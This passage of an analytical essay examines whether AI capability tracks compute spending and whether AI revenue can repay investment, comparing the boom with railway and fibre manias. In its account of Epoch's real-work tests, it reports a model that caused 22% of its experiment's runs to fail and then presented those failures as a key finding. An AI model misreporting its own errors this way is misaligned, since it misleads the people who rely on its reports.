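The trend in these forecasts is already out of date. Public models reached a horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 170 hours, or about a month of work, in the autumn of 2027. One-month tasks at 50% reliability would arrive before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, and the slowdown would delay only longer or more reliable work. The 2026 data also provide a test of the relationship between compute and capability, which is a separate question.

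### The model against 2026

With a ratio near one, a tenfold rise in the horizon requires research compute to grow at least tenfold. Measured spending has grown more slowly, by about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But the model counts operations, and chips usually get cheaper. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the price of compute has historically fallen around 30% a year. At that rate, four times the money buys 5.7 times the operations, and the model predicts that the horizon grows about fivefold. But Todd also reports that prices rose 30% over four months in early 2026. If Anthropic paid 30% more for the whole year, it got only about three times the operations, and the model predicts about threefold growth.

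These totals include the cost of serving customers, so research compute may have grown faster than the total. But even if research had gone from about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 to all of it a year later, research compute would have grown 9.5-fold, allowing for falling prices. That would still be slightly too little, and it would have left no compute to run Claude for customers.

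METR also added much longer tasks in its November update, but they cannot be the main explanation for the acceleration. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's series to October 2024, long before the update, and Epoch's own index had sped up a few months earlier. However, Epoch found no acceleration in an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

Reinforcement learning is a stronger candidate. On three other measures, Epoch AI found that reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. It could not isolate the cause, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer in the same few months. Reinforcement learning can also grow much faster than a company's budget while it uses only a small part of that budget. If it starts at 10% of research compute, and a developer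 expands it tenfold a year while the budget grows fourfold, its share rises to 25% after one year and 62.5% after two. In the third year it would need more than the whole budget, and from then on it can grow only as fast as the budget does. An analyst who measured progress during the first two years would overestimate how well that progress could withstand a funding cut.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

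AI developers have recently published data that bear on this question. They train a language model in two stages, pretraining and then reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how poor its predictions are at the end of that stage. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

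In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use them to set common limits on progress. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures for several OpenAI models. The capability scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

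| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. On the original ECI scale, Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o at 1.77 and o3 at 2.51, which their formula converts into a 15-fold difference in time horizon. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either model but scores 12 points below o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

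These comparisons show that the gains came from something other than better pretraining. They are weaker evidence that the gains were cheap, because reinforcement learning also uses compute and reasoning models use more compute per answer.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases far fewer. A run of that size costs about $140 million at the chip speed and $2 hourly rent assumed earlier, or about half a percent of Anthropic's estimated compute spending for a year. Larger final runs therefore cannot account for most of the rise in its spending. Some models may be exceptions, such as Claude Mythos, a spring 2026 model that Todd guessed was about five times as large as its predecessor because it cost about five times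 as much to use. Even so, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Progress in pretraining has also sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. A drop in loss equal to the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would have taken more than a year at the old rate and takes about ten weeks at the new one. Reinforcement learning cannot explain the change, because loss is measured before that stage of training. Larger training runs, better data or better model designs could, but the loss figures alone cannot separate their effects. Because OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase, training on more code of that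 kind would lower the figure without an equal improvement on other text.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress are usually yearly factors. A factor of 3 means that a developer can reach the same capability with a third of the compute a year later. Whitfill and colleagues used their model to derive the growth of effective compute, dividing the growth of the time horizon by γ, and then subtracted the growth of actual training compute. Ho and colleagues used capability scores instead of time horizons.

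*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of capability, the analysis takes the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them and fits a line to their compute over time.

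Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model design cut it 3.7-fold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
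| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models, public methods, 2019–2025 | about 1.9 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, including training after pretraining | 3.5 (95% interval 1.9 to 37) |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability scores | about 6 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

The lowest figure is a yearly average of the experiment's two combined gains. It leaves out unpublished methods and reinforcement learning, so it probably understates what the leading developers achieve. MIRI's lower figure is the median across capability levels, and its higher one is an average using the author's subjective weights. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because a later developer can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers. MIRI's figures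 also rely on outside estimates of training compute, and McCandlish says people tend to overestimate the compute used to train Anthropic's models. If the estimate for the first model to reach a level is too high, the later fall in compute looks steeper than it was.

For a company at the frontier, 3.5 to 6 is therefore the more relevant range. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, compute directly supplies 53% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. With a factor of 6, it supplies 44%, and with 20 it supplies 32%. If algorithms kept improving at the same speed without extra money, freezing compute would slow progress by between a third and a half. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the same freeze would eventually stop progress.

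### AI as a researcher

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not researchers' labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. AI systems that do research could make that assumption wrong. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI systems were contributing. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR reviewed training compute, staffing and the scores of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubling in the pace of progress. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

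The doubling is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the comparison included other developers' models. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation.

AI must speed up researchers by far more than it speeds up progress, because progress also depends on compute. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, does the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose a year's progress consists of one unit from training compute and two from algorithms. Doubling it to six units without extra training compute requires five units from algorithms, or 2.5 times as many. If compute and algorithms had contributed equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute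 to test their ideas, and if experiments and labour matter equally, tripling the output with the same experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that doubling progress requires speeding up researchers by about 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 by now, since a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

Earlier estimates were much lower. In the spring, Todd cited a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Cotra's arithmetic gives nearly the same result for that input, so the two differ over how much faster researchers have become. A July note by METR (2026) guessed that overall progress would double if researchers became about 3.5 times as fast.

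The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation of METR's finding in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's public models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, AI researchers contributed little, and the gain may fade as reinforcement learning takes up more of the budget.

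METR could check this because Anthropic gave it data on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each area, according to a METR passage quoted by Mowshowitz. METR's attribution to AI therefore carries more weight than an outsider's reading of public scores, despite the redactions. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July.

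### What better algorithms cost

Even if algorithms now drive most progress, a funding cut could slow their development. Epoch AI found that experiments and trial runs cost more than final training runs, which means that the search for better algorithms takes most of a developer's research compute. Using AI to speed up research also takes compute. An Anthropic employee who works ten times as fast with Claude uses chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments or paying customers. A shortage of money would therefore reduce both the experiments and the labour available to plan them.

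Some algorithms also help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company uses 10²⁵ operations to train a model in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so efficiency appears to have risen about 3.3-fold. But at the 2025 scale, the new algorithms only match what the old ones would achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a 2.5-fold gain. In this example, about a quarter of the measured gain, on a log scale, would vanish if training runs stopped growing.

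Davidson considers this effect small, because companies probably measure their gains every few months, and compute grows little in that time. The effect could be larger over a longer period. Patel and Han argue that better model design helped mainly by preventing the failures that occur as models and clusters grow, which made it possible to use more compute. A developer whose clusters stopped growing would have less use for that kind of progress.

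The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes staff gives a rough estimate of how much progress would slow if compute stopped growing. If research compute had been growing fourfold a year and staff 1.6-fold, freezing compute while staff kept growing would leave about a seventh of the previous growth in the time horizon. If AI assistance made effective research labour triple every year, about a third would remain. The calculation assumes that researchers can keep replacing experiments with thought, and that the AI labour needs no extra chips.

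Better data on how developers use their compute would narrow this range. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates compute and how much of its research is done by AI, and gives a first snapshot of both. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the key figures from inside the company. If research compute grew slowly for a year while capability kept improving at the same pace, that would be strong evidence against a fixed link between the two.

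## Why better AI need not repay what it cost

A spending-to-capability ratio measures how cheaply a company improves its models, but investors get their money back from what customers pay. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first on GDPx, a benchmark of professional work in eleven fields including finance, law and chip design. Yet *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites press reports that the company's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders mostly blamed the model's poor reception, though the model had been on sale for only two weeks, so its reception cannot explain the whole two months. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026), which ranked the model first, also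 rated it poor at software engineering, a major source of AI sales.

### Falling prices and close rivals

Suppose a developer charges $1 for an answer that costs 50 cents to produce, and uses the other 50 cents to recover the cost of training. A better algorithm then cuts the cost of an answer to 5 cents. If the price stayed at $1, the developer would keep 95 cents. But if a rival has a similar algorithm, competition may push the price down to 10 cents. The profit margin is still 50%, but the developer now keeps only 5 cents per answer and has to sell ten times as many answers to recover the same training cost.

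The price of a fixed benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. Customers who are happy with last year's capability can therefore pay a small fraction of last year's bill, unless the developer persuades them to use far more of it or to move to a better model. Even the better model may not cost more. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 considerably cheaper than its predecessor, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. He expects that for most purposes it will be no appreciable improvement on Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Kan and colleagues likewise observe that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2. The extra capability earns money mainly on hard or long tasks.

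A developer can charge a premium while its model is clearly the best, but the lead rarely lasts. In the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, which put it about two months behind at the recent pace of about 20 points a year. Customers can also switch quickly, because software that uses one model can often use another after small changes. According to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese business report from Huxiu, GPT-6.2 received 5.9% of spending on models through APIs, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its release.

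Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025) lists competition as one of six things to watch. If a few large providers dominate, they can set prices, but many competitors would make ambitious revenue targets hard to reach.

### High scores and unfinished work

Benchmark gains also fail to produce sales when a model's work is not good enough to use. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round of Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work. Six models attempted 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

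The researchers graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues, where 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that a November round covered newer models, including those two, and that none of the six met the standard.

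Benchmarks seldom catch the kind of mistakes these models made. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put so much information in the chart that it was unreadable.

A customer who receives work like this still has to pay someone to check and repair it. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, and they offer this as a possible reason why AI's economic effects lag behind its scores. Sales could also rise suddenly, because a score can climb for a year without saving customers much before one more improvement makes AI worth buying for the whole task. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, from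 the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The test is small, though, and covers one employer with demanding standards.

The Remote Labor Index, a larger test, gives a similar picture. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with the work of a paid professional, and the headline figure is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). That is fast progress, but a buyer would still need a person for about five out of six projects. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that such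 projects are better defined and more self-contained than most jobs, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

### Customers who pay before they profit

Companies can buy a lot of AI before they know whether it pays. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* reports that Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in four months and then capped employees' use. A senior executive said the spending was getting "harder to justify". Anthropic's sales grew rapidly over the same four months. GitHub, whose programming assistant Copilot has millions of users, began to charge by usage, and the cost of heavy use shocked many users. Continuum Economics' *AI Boom and Bust?* names Walmart as another large company that cut back over cost.

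Axios also cites a survey of 951 large companies by the consultancy Bain, which found that savings from AI were far below projections, although most of the companies planned to spend more. Revenue can therefore keep growing for a while even if customers gain little, so it is a late sign of weak demand. However, the companies complaining are early adopters, and most businesses have barely started using AI. Some companies also report clear gains. Bank of America says AI coding tools cut its development time by 30%, equivalent to the work of about 2,000 full-time engineers.

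### Dividing investment by revenue

The capex-to-revenue ratio compares AI investment with sales, without measuring capability. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, made an early and widely quoted calculation of this ratio in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). Cahn took Nvidia's expected data-centre sales of $150 billion a year and doubled them, because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre. He doubled the figure again to allow the companies that use the chips a 50% gross margin. This gave $600 billion as the AI revenue needed to pay for a year's purchases, when OpenAI's sales were about $3.4 billion a year. The same method had given $200 billion in 2023. Cahn's first essay described that sum as revenue over the lifetime of the chips, so it is not a yearly sales target.

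The technology analyst Azeem Azhar uses the ratio of investment to revenue as one of five gauges. The other four track AI capex as a share of the economy, AI revenue growth, share valuations, and the quality of the funding. Azhar (2026), in *Why $650 billion in AI investment is not a bubble*, reported that the ratio had fallen from 6.1 to 4.7 in five months and was on course to drop below 3 by the second quarter of 2026. None of the five gauges was at its danger level, and two were at an intermediate one. A ratio of 4.7 was still higher than the peak Azhar gives for the telecoms bubble, so the ratio was reassuring only because it was falling.

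Azhar's revenue figure rose from $772 million a month in January 2024 to $13.8 billion in December 2025, an annual rate of $166 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $105 billion a year only by August 2026, so at least $60 billion of Azhar's total probably came from other companies, such as cloud providers selling AI services. If the total also includes the rent that developers pay for computing, it counts some customers' money twice.

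Those figures allow a rough update for late 2026. Huxiu puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $118 billion, and the four largest companies' planned capex of at least $720 billion is 6.1 times that. If other companies' AI sales have stayed at their December level or grown, total sales are at least $178 billion and the ratio is 4.0 or lower. Azhar's forecast of a ratio below 3 would require sales of more than $240 billion.

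Sceptics use a much smaller revenue figure. *The Emperor's New Compute*, an investment newsletter, counts only the $25–30 billion a year that it considers verifiable under American accounting rules, which gives a ratio of 28. OpenAI and Anthropic earned about that much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

| Calculation | Investment | What counts as AI revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Emperor's New Compute* | about $730bn | $25–30bn of sales it considers verifiable | 28 |
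| Two developers, late 2026 | $720bn | OpenAI and Anthropic, $118bn | 6.1 |
| Azhar, early 2026 | AI investment | AI sales across the industry | 4.7 |
| Wider total, late 2026 | $720bn | two developers plus others, at least $178bn | 4.0 or lower |

Revenue differs by a factor of about seven between the top and bottom rows, while investment hardly differs. A ratio is therefore useful mainly for tracking change over time under a single definition.

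### What one year's spending has to earn

Dividing a year's investment by a year's sales treats a data centre as if it lasted only one year. A payback calculation spreads the cost over the life of the equipment. If the four companies spend $720 billion and write it off over five years, depreciation is $144 billion a year. Assuming depreciation takes up half of revenue and the other half covers electricity, staff, research and profit, the companies need sales of $288 billion a year for five years. If the equipment lasts only three years, depreciation rises to $240 billion a year and the sales needed rise to $480 billion a year.

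Buildings last longer than chips, which lowers these figures. The second half of the table assumes that 65% of the money buys computing equipment and the rest buys buildings and other assets that last 20 years.

| Assumption | Yearly depreciation | Yearly sales needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything lasts five years | $144bn | $288bn |
| Everything lasts three years | $240bn | $480bn |
| Equipment five years, buildings 20 | $106bn | $212bn |
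| Equipment three years, buildings 20 | $169bn | $337bn |

Some of the $720 billion is not for AI. If a third goes to other things, every figure in the table falls by a third, and the first becomes $192 billion. Google and Meta also use AI chips to improve their advertising and search, and the extra money appears as advertising revenue, which no measure of AI sales includes.

The calculation also covers only one year's purchases. If the four companies spend $720 billion every year and write off each year's spending over five years, the annual charge rises by $144 billion a year until it reaches $720 billion in the fifth, when they need sales of $1.44 trillion. The next table compares that requirement with the two developers' sales, which start at $118 billion in the first year.

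| Year | Sales needed | Sales if they double yearly | Sales if they grow 50% yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $288bn | $118bn | $118bn |
| 2 | $576bn | $236bn | $177bn |
| 3 | $864bn | $472bn | $266bn |
| 4 | $1,152bn | $944bn | $398bn |
| 5 | $1,440bn | $1,888bn | $597bn |

Sales overtake the requirement in the fifth year if they double every year, and in the eighth if they grow by 50% a year. Sales by other companies would make both dates earlier, and further growth in capex would make them later. Shareholders and lenders therefore have to judge how long fast growth will last, which they can't determine from any capability measure.

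### How long a chip earns money

The choice between three and five years changes the answer as much as any assumption about sales. Evidence from older chips supports Alphabet's assumption that servers last six years, but it comes from a shortage. Azhar points out that A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020, are still in service because customers are paying to use every available chip.

In a glut, an old chip can become worthless while it still works. Suppose an old chip does one unit of work an hour and a new one does four, and each costs 50 cents an hour to power and maintain. If a unit sells for $1, the old chip earns 50 cents an hour after those costs and the new one earns $3.50. If the price drops to 40 cents, the new chip still earns $1.10, but the old one loses 10 cents for every hour it runs. Its owner will switch it off, even if it has three years left in the accounts. A correction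 that left data centres half empty would therefore shorten the useful lives of chips, and companies would need higher sales to recover the chips' cost just as customers were cutting back.

New chips may also be pulling ahead of old ones faster at running AI agents, the work that is growing most. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and on fast links between chips, so an old chip can fall further behind at running them than its raw speed suggests.

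### The case that revenue is catching up

Anthropic's results are the best evidence for the optimists. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate more than seven times that of November 2025, while its compute spending grew about fourfold a year. Revenue covered all of the quarter's compute costs, including research on future models, and left about $7 billion for staff and everything else. A company in that position can increase its spending without depending entirely on new investors.

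Slow adoption across the economy may matter less if a few industries pay a lot for AI. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors that earn a high return on the best models. When their benchmark launched, the top model scored only 12%, which leaves much valuable work for later models. Demand for computing could also grow without new customers. Azhar estimates that a request handled by an agent can use 10 to 40 times as many tokens as a chatbot's reply, and says that AWS lost a $10 million contract because it could not guarantee the capacity.

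OpenAI also has many customers. Huxiu reports that ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users at the start of December, and that annualized advertising revenue rose from $2 billion to $3 billion. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that the company, in reply to questions, named advertising and cybersecurity as sources of growth. Its revenue had grown by nearly 50% in the third quarter, so two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting halt in growth.

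### The case that it is not

Pessimists can point out that the growth now comes largely from one company. In October OpenAI expected to end the year with annualized revenue of $70 billion or more, and at the end of November it was $20 billion short. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion and its operating loss $13.5 billion, so it spent about $2.35 for every dollar it earned. Huxiu puts its expected cash burn for 2026 at $45 billion, 80% more than the company forecast at the start of the year, and the forecast for 2027 is another $40 billion.

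The headline revenue figures are also less certain than they look. According to Landymore, OpenAI adds income from current subscriptions to a projection of a full year's usage based on recent data. If companies such as Uber cap their use, the projected income can disappear without anyone cancelling a contract. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion equals $40 billion a year, a fifth less than its annualized figure, and using the lower number raises the ratio of capex to revenue.

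AI may not add enough to the economy to repay the spending. *AI Capex Arms Race* cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, who projects that AI will raise GDP by a total of only 1.1–1.6% over ten years. In an American economy of about $30 trillion, that would be worth $330–480 billion a year by the tenth year. Under the assumptions above, repaying a single year of capex takes $212–480 billion in yearly sales, and customers will pay AI companies only part of what they gain. Foreign customers would add to the total, but probably not enough to pay for several years of spending at the 2026 rate.

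Acemoglu's projection assumes that AI can do only about 5% of economic tasks cost-effectively at current prices. That share should grow as AI gets cheaper and better, and with prices falling 13-fold a year, any estimate based on current prices will soon be too low. Falling prices also reduce what developers earn from each task, so AI could turn out to be far more useful than Acemoglu expects and still give its investors a poor return.

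## What railways, fibre networks and earlier AI booms show

Useful technologies have given their investors poor returns before. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) quotes an 1855 judgement in *The Economist* that Britain's railways were an honour to the age but, commercially, "great failures". Telecom companies built the networks that made internet access cheap, then went bankrupt after 2000. Both technologies worked, so investors could not have foreseen their losses from any measure of technical progress. By contrast, AI research lost funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s largely because the technology did not work well enough.

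| Episode | Peak yearly investment as a share of GDP | Technical return on the money | The fall | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | 7.3% | Cost per mile roughly level | Shares in one line fell 83% | The network, which grew until the 1920s |
| American railways to 1873 | 3–4% (average for the boom) | Longer-lasting rails, getting cheaper | About a quarter of railway companies went bankrupt | The track, often under new owners |
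| Fibre and dot-com companies, 1996–2002 | Probably under 1% for long-distance fibre | Capacity per dollar soared | The Nasdaq index fell 78% | Conduits, cheap bandwidth and some companies |
| AI research, 1970s | Negligible | Far below what researchers had promised | British and American agencies cut funding | A few university groups |
| Expert systems, late 1980s | About 0.01% | Good on narrow tasks only | The market for specialised AI computers collapsed | Software techniques |

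The American railway figure is a rough estimate. Builders added about 33,000 miles of track between 1868 and 1873. At $40,000–50,000 a mile, they spent $260–330 million a year, or about 3–4% of an $8 billion economy. The $720 billion or more that the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026 is about 2.4% of American GDP, though part of it pays for projects abroad or unrelated to AI.

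### Britain's two railway booms

Private investors, most of them new to shares, paid for nearly all of Britain's railways. Companies needed Parliament's permission to take land, so speculation showed up in the permissions before it showed up in spending. Parliament authorised 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, but only 8 in 1850. Spending peaked in 1847. The ratios below are based on yearly figures from Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology manias.

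| Year | Investment | Share of GDP | Railway revenue | Investment divided by revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | £5.0m | 1.0% | £5.0m | 1.0 | £2,328 |
| 1845 | £13.1m | 2.4% | £6.1m | 2.1 | £2,499 |
| 1846 | £30.0m | 5.2% | £7.5m | 4.0 | £2,470 |
| 1847 | £43.9m | 7.3% | £8.4m | 5.2 | £2,129 |
| 1848 | £33.1m | 5.7% | £9.8m | 3.4 | £1,833 |
| 1850 | £13.1m | 2.5% | £12.7m | 1.0 | £1,918 |

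For British railways, the ratio of investment to revenue peaked at 5.2, which is within the range of 4.0 to 6.1 for AI in 2026. The peak came too late to help investors, because speculation was at its height in the autumn of 1845, when the ratio was only 2.1, and share prices were already falling as it climbed. Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York and North Midland Railway fell from £120 to £20. Shareholders kept paying for construction because only a finished line would earn anything.

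A technical ratio such as spending per mile of track would have given no sign of the railway correction. Companies had spent about £36,000 for each mile open in 1845, and they spent about £38,000 for each mile they added over the next five years. But each new mile attracted less traffic. Revenue per mile fell by 27% between 1845 and 1848 and did not recover until 1856.

Odlyzko argues that simple arithmetic would have exposed the problem with Britain's railway plans. Britain had 2,400 miles of railway, and promoters were planning a network of 20,000–30,000 miles by about 1850. At £37,000 a mile, the extra track would have cost £650 million to £1 billion, while Britain's GDP was £537 million in 1845. Investors were implicitly expecting revenue of £60 million a year, more than 10% of GDP, but actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. In the 1830s, companies had hired "traffic takers" to count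 the existing traffic on roads and canals and forecast revenue from it. Their forecasts were remarkably accurate, and that success encouraged the second boom, in which the same method failed.

By the same check, five years of AI capital spending at the 2026 rate would require about $1.44 trillion in yearly sales under the simplest assumptions, or 4.8% of American GDP. British railway revenue reached 6.0% of GDP in 1905, half a century after the crash. So the AI target is conceivable, but the railway investors also backed an important technology and expected people to pay for it sooner than they did.

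The British railway mania of the 1840s ended badly, but *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes an earlier one, in the 1830s, that made money for its investors. The earlier mania was equivalent to about $2 trillion in the modern American economy. Its promoters had extrapolated from a couple of successful lines, and their critics had good arguments. Share prices collapsed in 1837, but the lines opened and prospered, and by the mid-1840s people regarded the crash as premature. Railway investment had peaked at 2.0% of GDP in 1839, which is closer to the AI figure than the 7.3% of 1847.

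America's railway boom ended in September 1873 with the failure of Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had been selling bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, and 89 of the country's 364 railway companies went bankrupt. Companies that had borrowed to build lines through thinly settled country had to pay interest before settlers arrived, and better rails did not help them. The Northern Pacific reached the west coast in 1883.

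### Fibre and the cost of a good ratio

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable across the United States in the belief that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* found that it was roughly doubling every year. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold a year, or almost 17 million-fold over the six years from the end of 1994, when the main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month. Odlyzko calculated that, after six years of such growth, each of 500 million users would have had to send or receive 1.5 million bits a second around the clock, when most of them had modems limited to 28,000.

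The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days had been true for a short time in 1995 and 1996. It survived after that partly because people confused capacity with traffic. In *off-topic*, a message to the NANOG mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) says that executives at the internet carrier UUNet had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network. In another message to the list, he points to an April 1998 Commerce Department paper that attributed the claim to UUNet. Few people could check it. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, noted that nobody had real traffic data after 1995, when the government stopped running the main network.

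Fibre had an excellent technical ratio, but traffic on the link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States did not keep up with capacity. From May 1996 to February 2001, capacity grew by 165% a year and traffic by 88%. Overall, capacity rose about 100-fold and traffic about 20-fold, so the link ended up about a fifth as full as before. Extra capacity also brought in little extra traffic. When the network tripled the capacity of the badly congested link at the end of 1998, traffic grew faster only briefly.

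Falling costs can shrink a market's revenue when demand grows more slowly than capacity per dollar. If a network company spends the same amount each year while its capacity grows by 165% a year, its cost per unit of capacity falls by 62% a year. If competition makes prices fall just as fast and traffic grows by 88% a year, revenue falls by 29% a year.

An investor using a spending-to-capability ratio in 1999 would therefore have seen it keep improving as the glut worsened. The falling price of a fixed benchmark score puts the same pressure on AI developers, but they can also charge more for a better model. Telecom companies could not do this, because newer fibre did not make a message more useful.

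Goswami (2026, *The AI Investment Cycle*) estimates that 85–95% of the installed fibre was still unused at the peak. This overstates the waste, because carriers deliberately laid spare strands, but the spending still ruined many of the builders, including WorldCom and Global Crossing. Odlyzko puts the cost of the long-distance networks at about $100 billion over several years, or 1% of one year's GDP, while Goswami puts the cost of all the cable at hundreds of billions. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 572% between January 1995 and March 2000, then fell 78% by October 2002.

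Goswami describes the unused fibre as a gift to the next generation of companies, because by 2003 bandwidth was cheap enough for them to build businesses that used a lot of data. Odlyzko had already predicted, in *Internet growth myths*, that the glut would take a long time to clear. He later wrote on the NANOG mailing list that, in his impression, much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried any traffic, because better fibre came on the market. Carriers did reuse some of the empty conduits, the pipes that hold the cable, for the newer fibre. If he is right, the fibre, which was the most advanced part of the investment, lost its value, and only the trenches and conduits lasted.

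### The AI winters

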